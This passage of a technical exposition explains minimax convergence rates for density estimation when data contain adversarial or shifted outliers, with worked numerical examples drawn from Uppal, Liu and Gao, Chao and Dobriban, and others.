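Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2019), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation and Convergence of GANs under Besov IPM Losses*, extended this analysis from L^p losses in one dimension to Besov IPMs in any number of dimensions. Write p_d′ for the conjugate of p_d, so that 1/p_d + 1/p_d′ = 1. If σ_g ≥ D/p_g and p_d′ ≥ p_g, the minimax risk on clean data is, up to logarithmic factors,

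R(n) ≈ n^(−1/2) + n^( −(σ_g + σ_d) / (2σ_g + D) ) + n^( −(σ_g + σ_d − D/p_g + D/p_d′) / (2σ_g + D − 2D/p_g) ).

The slowest of the three terms sets the rate. If p_d′ is smaller than p_g, only the first two terms matter. The thresholding estimator achieves this rate, and a lower bound shows that no other method improves on it by more than logarithmic factors.

The n^(−1/2) term is the error in estimating a single average, and no amount of smoothness removes it.

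The middle term describes errors spread evenly over the whole space. Start from a flat density and add a ripple in every cell of level j, some up and some down. Smoothness limits their height to about 2^(−jσ_g). A cell holds about n·2^(−Dj) observations, and chance alone changes that number by a proportion of about √(2^(Dj)/n). Once the ripples are lower than this, the data cannot show which cells have been raised and which lowered. The coarsest level at which that happens satisfies

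2^j = n^( 1/(2σ_g + D) ),

and this is the level that Uppal and colleagues choose for j₀. The undetected ripples have height 2^(−jσ_g), and the loss discounts them by a further 2^(−jσ_d). Multiplying the two gives the middle term. Statisticians call this the dense case.

In the sparse case, behind the last term, the density has a single ripple at an unknown position. As the example at level 10 showed, a lone ripple may be much higher, up to about 2^(−j(σ_g − D/p_g)). It is easier to detect at a given level, so it has to be narrower to escape notice. The same comparison with chance variation now gives

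2^j = n^( 1/(2σ_g + D − 2D/p_g) ),

which is the choice of j₁. The ripple occupies only one cell, so its effect on the loss is its height times 2^(−j(σ_d + D/p_d′)). A large p_d′ means a loss that gives great weight to a big error in a small place, and then the last term can exceed the middle one. For example, with D = 4, p_g = 2 and p_d = 1.2, Uppal and colleagues find that the sparse term dominates when σ_g + 3σ_d is less than 4. Smoother test functions therefore move a problem out of the sparse regime.

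### Why linear estimators lose

A linear estimator must use the same resolution everywhere, which increases its error when the density has a few narrow features in unknown places. For example, suppose the density has bounded variation on the unit interval, the loss is L⁴, and n is a million, so σ_g = 1, p_g = 1 and p_d′ = 4. Such a density can have a spike of height 1 and any width w, and missing the spike gives an L⁴ error of w^(1/4).

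A histogram with bins of width h has random errors of about 1/√(nh) in every bin, and it blurs out spikes much narrower than h. With a million observations, the best compromise is h = n^(−2/3) = 0.0001, where the noise and the missed spikes each contribute an error of about 0.1. The thresholding estimator can use a coarse resolution of about 0.01 for the bulk of the density, with noise of about 0.01, and add fine wavelets only where the data show a spike. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it misses only spikes about 1/n wide, which contribute an error of n^(−1/4), or about 0.03. The error of a linear estimator such as the histogram shrinks like n^(−1/6), so it would need about a billion observations to match what thresholding achieves with a million.

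The general result has the same form. The linear rate is what the middle term would be if the density had the lower smoothness

σ′ = σ_g − D/p_g + D/p_d′

in place of σ_g. Donoho and colleagues had already explained the loss of smoothness in one dimension: a linear estimator benefits only from the smoothness that remains when one measures the density in the norm of the loss. Linear estimators fall behind when p_d′ > p_g and σ_d < D/2. The exception is p_d′ = ∞, as in the loss at the worst single point, where the two exponents coincide.

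Linear estimators can be at a disadvantage even when the dense term dominates. For densities of bounded variation under L² loss, the dense term sets the rate, and the squared error is of order n^(−2/3) for the best estimator and n^(−1/2) for the best linear one. Under total variation and Wasserstein loss, by contrast, p_d′ is 1, so it never exceeds p_g. These losses weight all parts of the space about equally, and a linear estimator attains the optimal rate.

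### The effect of dimension

For total variation and Wasserstein loss, the rate simplifies to

n^( −(σ_g + σ_d) / (2σ_g + D) ) + n^(−1/2).

The table below sets σ_g = 1 and n to one million. In 100 dimensions, the condition σ_g ≥ D/p_g requires p_g to be at least 100, so for simplicity the table uses p_g = ∞, which means the density is equally smooth everywhere. The values leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how far the error bound has fallen from a starting value of 1 rather than the errors one would measure.

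| Loss | Dimension | Rate | Value at n = 1,000,000 | Factor of extra data that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 | 8 |
| Wasserstein | 1 | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 4 |
| Total variation | 100 | n^(−1/102) | 0.87 | 2¹⁰², about 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Wasserstein | 100 | n^(−1/51) | 0.76 | 2⁵¹, about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

A million observations are plenty in one dimension, but in 100 dimensions they reduce the total variation bound by only 13 percent, because the estimator has to use a very coarse resolution. The formula for j₀ gives 2^j₀ = n^(1/102), which is about 1.15, less than the factor of 2 needed to halve the space once along each axis. Halving every axis would create 2¹⁰⁰ cells, about 10³⁰, and a million observations would leave nearly all of them empty.

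Wasserstein loss does only slightly better, and some of the gain comes from assuming a smooth density. Without that assumption (σ_g = 0), the Wasserstein rate is n^(−1/D) + n^(−1/2), which the empirical distribution achieves for D greater than 2. At D = 100, this rate is 0.87.

A smoother density or a smoother class of test functions could restore a fast rate in high dimensions. The density would have to be very smooth, since even a total variation rate of n^(−1/4) at D = 100 requires σ_g = 50. With smoother test functions, the middle term falls to n^(−1/2) or below exactly when σ_d ≥ D/2, whatever the smoothness of the density. Singh and colleagues found in 2018 that when σ_d exceeds D/2, the rate is n^(−1/2) with no smoothness assumption on the distribution.

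Smoother test functions make the loss much weaker. At D = 100, the test functions need a smoothness of at least 50, and the loss then multiplies differences at level j by 2^(−50j). Even at level 1, where the wavelets are half as wide as the whole space, that factor is about 10^(−15). An estimate can therefore converge quickly in this loss and still be wrong about almost every detail of the density.

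## Minimax rates when the outliers can be anything

Suppose a fraction ε of the observations comes from an outlier density g, which the adversary may choose freely as long as it is zero outside some bounded region. Under this arbitrary contamination, the adversary can concentrate all the outliers in a tiny region, so the damage depends on how heavily the loss weights large errors on small regions.

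Uppal and colleagues work out the cost for Besov IPMs in their Theorem 3. If σ_g > D/p_g and p_d′ ≥ p_g, the minimax risk is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

R(n, ε) ≈ R(n) + ε + ε^( (σ_g + σ_d + D/p_d′ − D/p_g) / (σ_g − D/p_g + D) ).

Here R(n) is the rate on clean data and D is the number of dimensions. As before, the target density has smoothness σ_g and index p_g, the test functions have smoothness σ_d and index p_d, and p_d′ is defined by 1/p_d + 1/p_d′ = 1.

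The last term, which we can call the spike term, does not contain n, so more data cannot reduce it. Its exponent can also be written as

1 − (D/p_d − σ_d) / (σ_g − D/p_g + D),

which is below 1 exactly when σ_d < D/p_d. Only then does the spike term exceed ε. For total variation and Wasserstein loss, p_d is infinite and D/p_d is zero, so the plain ε is the whole cost of contamination. For the sup-norm, the largest error at any single point, σ_d = 0 and p_d = 1, and the spike term always dominates. It would vanish for every loss if g had to stay below a fixed ceiling.

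### How outliers hide a bump

One can derive the spike term from a single bump. Take a target density with the same smoothness σ everywhere (the Hölder case, p_g = ∞). Over a distance δ such a density can rise by about δ^σ and no more. A bump of width δ therefore has height δ^σ and covers a volume of δ^D, so it contains a probability of about

δ^σ · δ^D = δ^(σ+D).

One possible target is flat. Another has a bump of width δ and, next to it, a dip of the same size, so that the total probability is still 1. If the target is flat, the adversary places outliers where the bump would be; otherwise, it fills the dip with them. Either way, the data have the same distribution, which is raised at the bump's location and level at the dip's.

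This works as long as the bump contains no more probability than the outliers can supply, which is about ε. Setting δ^(σ+D) = ε gives the width of the tallest bump that outliers can hide,

δ = ε^(1/(σ+D)).

In one dimension with σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bump is 0.1 wide and 0.1 high, ignoring constants. A narrower bump must be lower to satisfy the smoothness condition, and a wider one must be lower so that the outliers can still produce it.

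The error from confusing the two targets depends on the loss:

- Under the sup-norm it is the height of the bump, δ^σ = ε^(σ/(σ+D)), or 0.1 in the example.
- Under L² loss it is the height times the square root of the volume, δ^(σ+D/2) = ε^((σ+D/2)/(σ+D)), or about 0.03.
- Under total variation it is the probability in the bump, which is ε, or 0.01.
- Under Wasserstein loss it is that probability times the distance it has to travel, ε · δ, or 0.001.

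Under Wasserstein loss the adversary does better with a wide, shallow ripple. A ripple as wide as the whole space and about ε high moves a probability of ε over a distance of order 1, so the error is of order ε. This ripple produces the plain ε in the theorem, and it determines how much error the outliers cause under all sufficiently smooth losses.

The general formula follows in the same way. When p_g is finite, a single bump can be as high as δ^(σ_g − D/p_g). It then contains probability δ^(σ_g − D/p_g + D), which explains the denominator of the exponent. A test function of the same width can reach a height of δ^(σ_d − D/p_d), and multiplying this height by the probability in the bump gives the numerator. Taller bumps help the adversary, so with σ_g = 1, D = 1 and ε = 0.01, changing p_g from infinity to 2 raises the sup-norm error from 0.1 to about 0.22.

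### Estimating the density at one point

The bump shows that a certain error is unavoidable. To show that no larger one is necessary, somebody has to exhibit an estimator that achieves it, and this is easiest when the aim is to estimate the density at a single point x₀. Liu and Gao solved that problem in one dimension. For a target of smoothness β, they found that the squared error is of the order of the larger of

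n^(−2β/(2β+1)) and ε^(2β/(β+1)).

Before squaring, the contamination part is ε^(β/(β+1)), the same as the sup-norm error in one dimension.

A kernel estimator achieves this rate if the statistician chooses its bandwidth h to account for the outliers. Smoothing over a distance h biases the estimate by about h^β. In the worst case, the outliers all lie within h of x₀ and raise the estimate by about ε/h. With a million clean observations and β = 1, the best bandwidth is 0.01 and the error is about 0.01. But if one percent of the observations are outliers, they can add 0.01/0.01 = 1 to the estimate at that bandwidth, which is as much as the average density on the unit interval.

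A bandwidth of 0.1 reduces the outliers' contribution to 0.1 and increases the blur to 0.1, while the random error is only about 0.003. In general, the two systematic errors balance at h = ε^(1/(β+1)), the width of the tallest bump that outliers can hide. The best bandwidth is the larger of this value and the best bandwidth for clean data.

Estimating a whole density can be easier than estimating it at one point. A referee asked for an explanation of this in the reviews that NeurIPS posted for *Robust Density Estimation under Besov IPM Losses* (2020). In the pointwise problem, the adversary knows which point counts and can place the bump there, so the bump's full height enters the error. L² loss averages over the whole space, so a bump of height 0.1 that covers a tenth of the space contributes only 0.1 × √0.1, or about 0.03. The sup-norm does not average, which is why Uppal and colleagues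 find it as hard as the pointwise problem.

### Capping the resolution

For a whole density, Uppal and colleagues use the wavelet thresholding estimator with two changes. They divide it by 1 − ε, because the clean observations supply only that share of every average, and they put a cap on its finest level. Its error is at most the sum of five parts:

1. the random error in the coefficients of the father wavelets, which describe the coarsest shape;
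2. the random error in the wavelet coefficients up to level j₀;
3. the error in the thresholded coefficients between j₀ and j₁;
4. the blur from dropping everything finer than j₁;
5. the misspecification error, which is the outliers' own contribution to the estimate.

The misspecification error is new. On clean data the other four set the rate, and a finer j₁ reduces the blur. With outliers in the data, a finer j₁ can also make the misspecification error worse. Up to constants it is at most

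ε · (1 + 2^( j₁(D/p_d − σ_d) )).

For the sup-norm in one dimension, this is about ε · 2^j₁. Putting one percent of the data into one cell raises the estimated density there by 0.1 if the cell is a tenth of the interval wide, and by 10 if it is a thousandth wide. But when σ_d > D/p_d, the second part of the bound shrinks as the resolution increases, and spikes do no extra harm.

Thresholding does not remove such a spike, because it is designed to remove random noise and the pile of outliers would reappear in every new sample. Suppose 1% of a million observations lie almost at one point. A Haar wavelet of level 10 has height 2⁵ = 32, so the coefficient there is about 0.32. The threshold is K√(10/1,000,000), or about 0.003K, so the coefficient survives unless the constant K exceeds about 100.

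The estimator therefore has to stop at a coarser level. Uppal and colleagues choose

2^j₁ = min { n^( 1/(2σ_g + D − 2D/p_g) ), ε^( −1/(σ_g + D − D/p_g) ) }.

The first expression is the choice for clean data. The second is 1/δ, where δ is again the width of the tallest hidden bump. At that level the blur and the worst misspecification error are equal, and both match the spike term. Finer cells would not help in the worst case, because no one can distinguish a feature of the target narrower than δ from a cluster of outliers.

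The cap also limits the random errors. Outliers crowded into a cell make its count vary more from sample to sample. But at every level up to the cap, a typical cell has probability at least ε, so even if all the outliers land in one cell, they multiply its expected count by at most a constant. The random errors therefore satisfy the same bounds as for clean data.

This protection makes the estimate less accurate when the data are clean. If a statistician sets the cap for ε = 0.01 and then receives a million clean observations, the cells will be 0.1 wide and the sup-norm error will be about 0.1, when the data would have allowed an error of about 0.01. *Density estimation with atoms, and functional estimation for mixed discrete-continuous data* (2025) makes this criticism of Huber-robust estimators in general, and adds that they often require a known ε and typically fail to converge to the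 target.

The method in that paper converges, but for a much weaker form of contamination, in which the outliers fall on exactly repeated values. Two draws from a density never coincide exactly, so any repeated value must be an outlier. The most extreme spike is therefore the easiest to remove. An adversary can avoid repeated values by spreading the outliers over a small interval.

### One percent contamination

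The table shows the error that contamination adds when σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and the density is equally smooth everywhere. The values leave out constants and logarithmic factors. More data does not reduce this error.

| Loss | Power of ε in one dimension | Error, D = 1 | Error, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| L², lower bound | 3/4 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
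| L², upper bound | 2/3 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Sup-norm | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.96 |

Under total variation, the error from contamination does not depend on the dimension. In 100 dimensions it is also small beside the error on clean data, which is still about 0.87 after a million observations. Under the sup-norm, contamination alone prevents any useful estimate in 100 dimensions. The tallest bump that contamination can hide is ε^(1/101) wide, or about 0.96 when ε is one percent, so outliers making up one percent of the data can imitate a feature nearly as wide as the whole space and nearly as high as the density.

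The upper and lower bounds of Uppal and colleagues do not match for L² loss. Equally smooth densities have p_g = ∞ and L² loss has p_d′ = 2, which violates the condition p_d′ ≥ p_g. The spike term in Theorem 3 is still a valid lower bound, but the upper bound has a smaller exponent, (σ_g + σ_d)/(σ_g + D/p_d).

A histogram with bins of width h shows where the weaker upper bound comes from. In one dimension with σ = 1, averaging the density within each bin can cause an error of h in every bin, and hence an L² error of h. Outliers piled into one bin raise it by ε/h, which is an L² error of ε/√h. Narrowing the bins reduces the first error but increases the second. The two are equal at h = ε^(2/3), or 0.046 for ε = 0.01, and the total error is then of that order. Uppal and colleagues did not know whether thresholding could do better, but they conjectured that replacing the plain averages used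 to estimate the wavelet coefficients with more robust ones might help.

Later papers derive rates for L² loss but do not settle this case. In *Adaptive minimax density estimation on ℝᵈ for Huber's contamination model* (2023), Zhang and Ren establish the minimax rate under L^p losses for Nikol'skii classes of densities, whose smoothness may differ by direction. Ren had described the result in *Robust Estimation and Inference under Huber's Contamination Model* (2021), a talk at the Chinese university SWUFE, which explained that with arbitrary outliers, the part of the rate involving ε depends on both the smoothness of the target and the loss.

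According to Liu and Neykov, these classes measure smoothness in an L^p norm. For L² loss this corresponds to p_g = 2, where Theorem 3 gives a rate of ε^(2/3). But a class with p_g = 2 also contains densities with taller isolated bumps, so its rate is only an upper bound for densities that are equally smooth everywhere. Liu and Neykov's own upper bound on the squared error is of order ε. It does not help in the one-dimensional example, where it gives an error of 0.1 before squaring.

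A short argument nevertheless closes the gap, and the lower bound turns out to be the right one. Let f be the difference between two equally smooth densities that are compatible with the same contaminated distribution. Then

∫ f² ≤ max |f| · ∫ |f|.

The integral of |f| is at most of order ε, because the total variation distance between the two densities is at most ε/(1−ε). The maximum of |f| is at most of order ε^(σ/(σ+D)), the height of the tallest hidden bump. In the example, the L² distance is therefore at most about √(0.1 × 0.01), or 0.03. With unlimited data, any density compatible with the observations is within that distance of the target. Jung and Gao use a similar two-step argument for Gaussian mixtures. They start from the Yatracos estimator's total variation guarantee and convert it into a Hellinger guarantee with an inequality between the two distances.

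For a finite sample, one can combine two histograms. With a million observations, σ = 1 and D = 1, one histogram can have bins 0.1 wide and the other bins 0.01 wide. The coarse histogram is accurate to about 0.1 at every point, even if all the outliers fall into one bin. Wherever the fine histogram differs from the coarse one by more than this margin, one replaces its value with the nearest value within the margin. The true density lies within the margin, so this correction never increases the error.

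After the correction, outliers can raise the estimate by at most about 0.1 at any point and about 0.01 in total area. They again contribute about 0.03 to the L² error, while the fine histogram's blur and random error remain about 0.01 each. The rate is n^(−1/3) + ε^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound.

The same construction works in higher dimensions, but it requires knowing ε and σ. Kernels replace histograms when the density is smoother. In 100 dimensions, the construction reduces the guaranteed contamination error from 0.91 to 0.10, so the larger bound reflects the limits of the simpler estimator rather than the limits of the data.

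### Linear estimators do equally well against outliers

On clean data, thresholding can beat every linear estimator. Theorem 4 of Uppal and colleagues shows that the rate for linear estimators under contamination is their clean-data rate plus the same two terms as in Theorem 3, ε and the spike term. Linear estimators converge more slowly in n, but their dependence on ε is the best possible.

Suppose the target has σ_g = 1 and p_g = 2 in one dimension, and the loss is L⁴. On clean data, thresholding has error of order n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−0.3) for the best linear estimator. For a million observations these are 0.010 and 0.016, and the linear estimator would need about 4.6 million observations to reach 0.010. The spike term, √ε, reaches 0.016 at ε = 0.00025, or 250 outliers in a million observations. Above that level the two estimators have errors of the same order. At one percent contamination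 both errors are about 0.1.

The advantage disappears because it depended on keeping the narrow features of the data. When some of those features may be clusters of outliers, both estimators are limited to the same coarse resolution. Neither estimator identifies individual outliers.

Simple averages are also optimal for a distribution over a finite list of values, which is closer to text. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) studies this problem under several forms of contamination and finds different minimax rates for total variation, Hellinger and L² loss. The sample average, here the observed share of each value, attains all three rates.

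In this setting, outliers can raise the probability of any one value by at most ε, so L² loss has no spike term and the L² error from outliers is of order ε rather than ε^(3/4). The Hellinger error can still reach √ε, because Hellinger distance is very sensitive to probability added to a value whose true probability is zero.

### How many outliers a large sample tolerates

Contamination does not worsen the convergence rate as long as the contamination terms are no larger than the error on clean data. Uppal and colleagues call the largest ε for which this holds the asymptotic breakdown point, which differs from the classical breakdown point.

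For sufficiently smooth losses the calculation is simple. The clean error is of order n^(−1/2) and the contamination error is of order ε, so the tolerated fraction is about 1/√n and the tolerated number is about

n · (1/√n) = √n.

With one billion observations, the tolerated number is about 32,000 outliers, or 0.003 percent of the sample. A hundred times as much data raises the tolerated number by a factor of ten and lowers the tolerated fraction by the same factor. A fixed number m of outliers is therefore tolerated once n exceeds m², which is 62,500 observations for 250 outliers.

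Other losses give different numbers. The next table again assumes σ = 1, D = 1 and a density equally smooth everywhere, with n = one billion. The L² row uses the combined histograms.

| Loss | Error on clean data | Error from contamination | Outliers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | ε | 1,000,000 |
| L² | 0.001 | ε^(3/4) | 100,000 |
| Wasserstein, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.00003 | ε | 32,000 |
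| Sup-norm | 0.001 | ε^(1/2) | 1,000 |

Total variation tolerates the most outliers only because its clean error is 32 times that of Wasserstein loss, while contamination adds the same error under both. The sup-norm tolerates only 1,000 because it measures error at the worst point, where outliers can concentrate. Between the sup-norm and Kolmogorov–Smirnov loss, both with p_d = 1, the tolerance depends on the smoothness σ_d of the test functions. The tolerance stays at n^(1/3) until σ_d reaches 1/2, then rises to n^(1/2) at σ_d = 1.

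These numbers are only orders of magnitude. The theory leaves out constants, so a true tolerance of 3,000 or 300,000 would be as consistent with it as 32,000. Three of the four NeurIPS reviewers suggested tests on synthetic data or other experiments, which could have shown how large the constants are.

In high dimensions, a large tolerance can mean that the estimate is already poor. With D = 100, σ = 1 and a billion clean observations, the Wasserstein rate is about 0.67. By the definition above, the sample would tolerate 67 percent contamination, although no estimator can identify an arbitrary target once half of the data are outliers. A tolerance of √n has practical meaning only where the clean error falls like 1/√n, which in 100 dimensions requires very smooth test functions.

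## Restricted outliers, an unknown fraction and small shifts of every point

Arbitrary outliers do the most damage when they crowd into a small region. If their density g has to stay below a fixed ceiling, they cannot crowd, and the spike term disappears. Theorem 5 of Uppal and colleagues covers this case, bounded contamination. For a target with σ_g ≥ D/p_g and a contamination fraction ε of at most one half, the minimax risk is, up to logarithmic factors,

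R(n, ε) ≈ R(n) + ε.

The formula holds for every Besov loss, and the improvement is largest under the sup-norm. With a target of smoothness 1 and one percent outliers, the added sup-norm error falls from about 0.1 to 0.01 in one dimension and from 0.96 to 0.01 in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants. A one-dimensional sample of a billion observations tolerates a million outliers under the sup-norm instead of a thousand.

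### Why bounded outliers cannot build a spike

Consider a histogram cell of width h in D dimensions, which has volume h^D. If g never exceeds B, at most a share B·h^D of the outliers can fall into the cell. They raise the estimated density there by at most

ε · B · h^D / h^D = εB,

however small the cell is. In the earlier example, one percent of arbitrary outliers raised the estimate in a bin a thousandth of the interval wide by 10. With a ceiling of 2 they can raise it by only 0.02.

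The same cancellation occurs in the wavelet estimator. At level j, bounded outliers contribute an error of order ε·2^(−jσ_d), so finer levels increase the total by a logarithmic factor at most. The estimator therefore needs no cap on its resolution, and thresholding keeps its advantage over linear estimators at larger outlier fractions. In the earlier example with L⁴ loss and a million observations, it takes about 16,000 bounded outliers to remove that advantage, whereas 250 arbitrary outliers were enough.

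Requiring g to be smooth does not reduce the error further. Outliers whose density varies smoothly can still hide the wide, shallow ripple, about ε high, that produced the plain ε in the error under arbitrary contamination.

The height of the ceiling matters more, although the rate treats it as a constant. Outliers making up one percent of the data can hide the earlier bump, which is 0.1 wide and 0.1 high, with a density of only 10 over a tenth of the interval. A ceiling of 10 therefore gives no protection beyond constant factors in this example, while a ceiling of 2 reduces the error to about 0.02.

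Text consists of discrete symbols, so a bound on its density makes sense only after documents are mapped to points, for example with an embedding, which places similar documents close together. A thousand copies of one page then share a single point, which violates any finite bound, and near-identical copies form a cluster dense enough to violate any moderate one. A corpus builder can search for both, and deduplication removes many of them.

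The builder sees only the mixture, so a corpus without such clusters could still violate the assumption. If the mixture density never exceeds 2 and ε is 0.01, the outlier density could be as high as 2/0.01 = 200. The hidden bump raises the mixture density by only 0.1, and a topic that many people write about could do the same.

### Smooth outliers at a single point

Smoothness of g does help when the aim is to estimate the density at one point x₀. Liu and Gao describe this problem with four numbers: the contamination fraction ε, the smoothness β₀ of the target, the smoothness β₁ of the outlier density, and a limit m on the outlier density at x₀ itself. In one dimension, the minimax squared error is of the order of the largest of

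n^(−2β₀/(2β₀+1)), ε² · min(1, m)², and n^(−2β₁/(2β₁+1)) · ε^(2/(2β₁+1)).

The first term is the error on clean data, the second comes from outliers at x₀, and the third comes from outliers nearby. The third term remains even when m is zero, because any estimator has to use observations from a neighbourhood of x₀. The rougher g is, the faster it can rise away from x₀.

For example, with a million observations, ε = 0.1, β₀ = 2 and no outliers at x₀ itself, the clean error before squaring is about 0.004. The nearby outliers cause an error of about 0.01 if β₁ is 1/2, 0.005 if β₁ is 1, and 0.0025 if β₁ is 2. Without a limit on g(x₀), the error would be about 0.1.

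A kernel estimator achieves this rate, but it needs a narrower bandwidth than on clean data if the outliers' density is rough. With β₁ = 1/2, the bandwidth shrinks from about 0.06 to 0.01 to keep out the outliers on either side. Arbitrary outliers instead require a wider bandwidth, to dilute any spike they might form. A statistician who knows only that the data contain outliers therefore cannot tell whether to narrow or widen the bandwidth.

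The result is consistent with Theorem 5. The third term is a weighted geometric mean of 1/n and ε², so it never exceeds the larger of the two, and it affects the rate only when m is small. Estimating a whole density has no equivalent of a small m because, as Uppal and colleagues point out, g has a total probability of 1 within a bounded region and so cannot be close to zero everywhere.

In a corpus, a small m would mean that outliers are rare on a particular topic. A builder can test this by having reviewers read randomly chosen documents on that topic. If they find no outliers in 300 documents, the true share is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The test works only if the reviewers can recognize an outlier, which is hard when the text is fluent and deliberately wrong.

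### Working without the contamination fraction

The capped wavelet estimator needs ε to set its finest level, and Liu and Neykov also assume that ε is known. In practice, ε and the smoothness of the target are usually unknown. Statisticians call an estimator adaptive if it achieves nearly the same error without such information.

For bounded outliers, Uppal and colleagues construct an estimator that requires neither ε nor the smoothness of the target density. It omits the division by 1 − ε, which adds an error of at most order ε. It uses a fixed, wide range of wavelet levels, extending the range of Donoho and colleagues to D dimensions. Up to logarithmic factors, it achieves the rate R(n) + ε for every target smoothness that Theorem 5 allows and the chosen wavelets can characterize. The constant in its threshold still depends on an upper bound on the mixture density.

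This estimator does not estimate ε, so the user knows how the error depends on the contamination but not how large it is.

Not knowing ε can also increase the error itself at a single point. Suppose ten percent of the data are outliers and none of them are near x₀. The observed density there is 0.9 times the target density, so a statistician who knows ε can divide by 0.9 to correct it. A statistician who doesn't know ε can't rule out that the data are a clean sample from a target with a lower density at x₀. Liu and Gao prove that when ε is unknown, an error of order ε is unavoidable, however small m is.

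### Lepski's method

Under arbitrary contamination, the best bandwidth depends on both ε and the smoothness of the target. Liu and Gao choose it from the data with a procedure named after the statistician Oleg Lepski. If ε is known and the smoothness is not, the procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the kernel estimate at x₀ with bandwidths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, down to about 1/n.
2. Compare the estimate for each bandwidth h with the estimates for all smaller bandwidths l. Accept h if every difference is at most a constant times √(log n/(nl)) + ε/l, which is as much as chance and outliers can explain.
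3. Use the largest accepted bandwidth.

At larger bandwidths, some difference between estimates is too big to come from chance and outliers, so it must come from blur. If the smoothness β is known instead of ε, the reverse procedure selects the smallest bandwidth whose estimate differs from the estimate at every larger bandwidth l by at most a constant times l^β, the largest difference blur can cause.

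Either version increases the error by only a logarithmic factor. For β = 1 and a million observations, the clean part of the error rises from about 0.01 to 0.024, and the part due to contamination keeps its rate. With smooth outliers, even both unknowns together add little error, because the blur from the target and from the outliers grows with the bandwidth. The margin in step 2 then has to include only the chance term.

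| What the statistician knows | Cost with smooth outliers | Cost with arbitrary outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ε and smoothness | None | None |
| ε only | A logarithmic factor | A logarithmic factor |
| Smoothness only | No benefit from a small m | A logarithmic factor |
| Neither | Both of the costs above | No rate is possible |

The last cell contains an impossibility theorem. Liu and Gao prove that for any positive functions r₁ and r₂, however small their values, no estimator can guarantee a squared error of order n^(−r₁(β)) + ε^(r₂(β)) for all ε up to one half and all small values of β.

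For example, suppose the data look flat except for a narrow bump, about 0.015 wide and 0.66 high, which contains one percent of the observations. They could be a clean sample from a very rough density, since smoothness 0.1 permits such a bump (ignoring constants), or a sample from a flat density with one percent of outliers. An estimator that converges on clean data from rough densities has to keep the bump, so it errs by 0.66 in the second case. A statistician who knew that the target had smoothness 1 could limit the error to about 0.1. Rougher densities can have taller bumps with the same one percent of the probability, so the error in the contaminated case does not shrink like any fixed power of ε.

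The statistician still has some protection if they can specify a minimum smoothness. Liu and Gao show that the reverse procedure, run with that minimum, converges to the true value as n grows and ε goes to zero. The guarantee is weak when the minimum is low. With a minimum of 0.1, outliers making up one percent of the data can still cause an error of about 0.66.

A corpus builder cannot determine ε or the smoothness of the distribution of human writing from the data. Records of where documents came from may provide the upper limit on ε that Huber's model requires, for instance by showing what share of the corpus comes from pages that outsiders can edit. No such records exist for smoothness.

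### When every point moves a little

Huber's model leaves most observations exactly as they were. Some errors affect all of them, such as an extraction program that drops the accents from every page. Wasserstein contamination describes this kind of error. If X is a clean observation and X′ is the version in the data, the model requires

( E‖X′ − X‖^r )^(1/r) ≤ ε,

so ε is now a distance rather than a fraction. The power r, which is at least 1, determines how heavily long moves count. For r = 1 only the average distance matters, and the adversary may leave most points alone and move a few of them far. A larger r makes long moves more expensive.

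Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination*, give the minimax squared error for estimating a density of smoothness s at one point in p dimensions. It is of order

max { n^(−2s/(2s+p)), ε^(2s/(s+1+p/r)) }.

The result also requires the shifted density to be smooth, but how smooth it is does not affect the rate. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro suggested key steps for both the upper and lower bounds, which had not matched in earlier versions.

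An ordinary kernel estimator achieves the rate with bandwidth

h = max { n^(−1/(2s+p)), ε^(1/(s+1+p/r)) }.

The kernel is a smooth bump of width h and height about 1/h^p, so its slope is about 1/h^(p+1). Moving an observation a short distance changes its contribution by at most the slope times the distance. For r = 1, shifts that average ε so change the estimate by at most about ε/h^(p+1). For larger r, the bound falls to ε/h^(1+p/r), because the adversary can't move the few points near x₀ as far. Setting this bound equal to the blur, h^s, gives the second expression for the bandwidth.

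With p = 1, s = 1, r = 2 and a million observations on the unit interval, shifts of up to about 0.00001 leave the clean rate unchanged. Shifts of 0.01 require a bandwidth of about 0.16 and cause an error of about 0.16.

Dobriban contrasts this with Huber's model, in which standard averaging can be very sensitive to outliers. Under squared error and r = 2, Chao and Dobriban prove that the sample mean is exactly minimax, whereas in Huber's model a single distant outlier can make its error arbitrarily large. In one dimension, an adversary who shifts every point by the same amount ε produces a worst-case squared error of ε² + σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the clean data. An adversary who sees the whole sample can shift the points in the direction in which the sample mean already errs. The squared error then becomes (ε + σ/√n)², which is at most twice as large.

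The two models differ less for a density at one point than Dobriban's contrast suggests. Liu and Gao also use a kernel estimator with a wider bandwidth against arbitrary outliers, and it achieves the best rate there too. A bounded kernel already limits how much any one observation can contribute to the estimate.

A corpus builder can measure some of these shifts by comparing a sample of raw pages with the text extracted from them. That comparison misses changes made before the crawl. It also depends on the choice of distance, since adding "not" changes only a few characters but can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

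### Restricting the target instead

One can also leave the outliers arbitrary and restrict the target, as Jung and Gao do with their mixtures of Gaussians of known, equal width. For these targets, the Hellinger error that contamination forces is eventually much closer to ε than to √ε, and the Yatracos estimator comes close to that limit. Its squared error, for any δ > 0, is at most of order

ε^( 2 − 2(2+δ)/log log(1/ε) ) + n^(−1+o(1)),

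where o(1) stands for a quantity that goes to zero as n grows. No estimator can reduce the part due to contamination below order ε^(2 − 0.66/log log(1/ε)).

If constant factors are ignored, the upper bound improves on √ε only when ε is below about 10^(−24), far less than one document in any corpus. At ε = 0.01, the lower bound, also without constant factors, is about 0.03 before squaring, compared with 0.1 for √ε. The true error may drop below √ε at much larger fractions than 10^(−24), because the constants in the two exponents, 2 and 0.33, are far apart.

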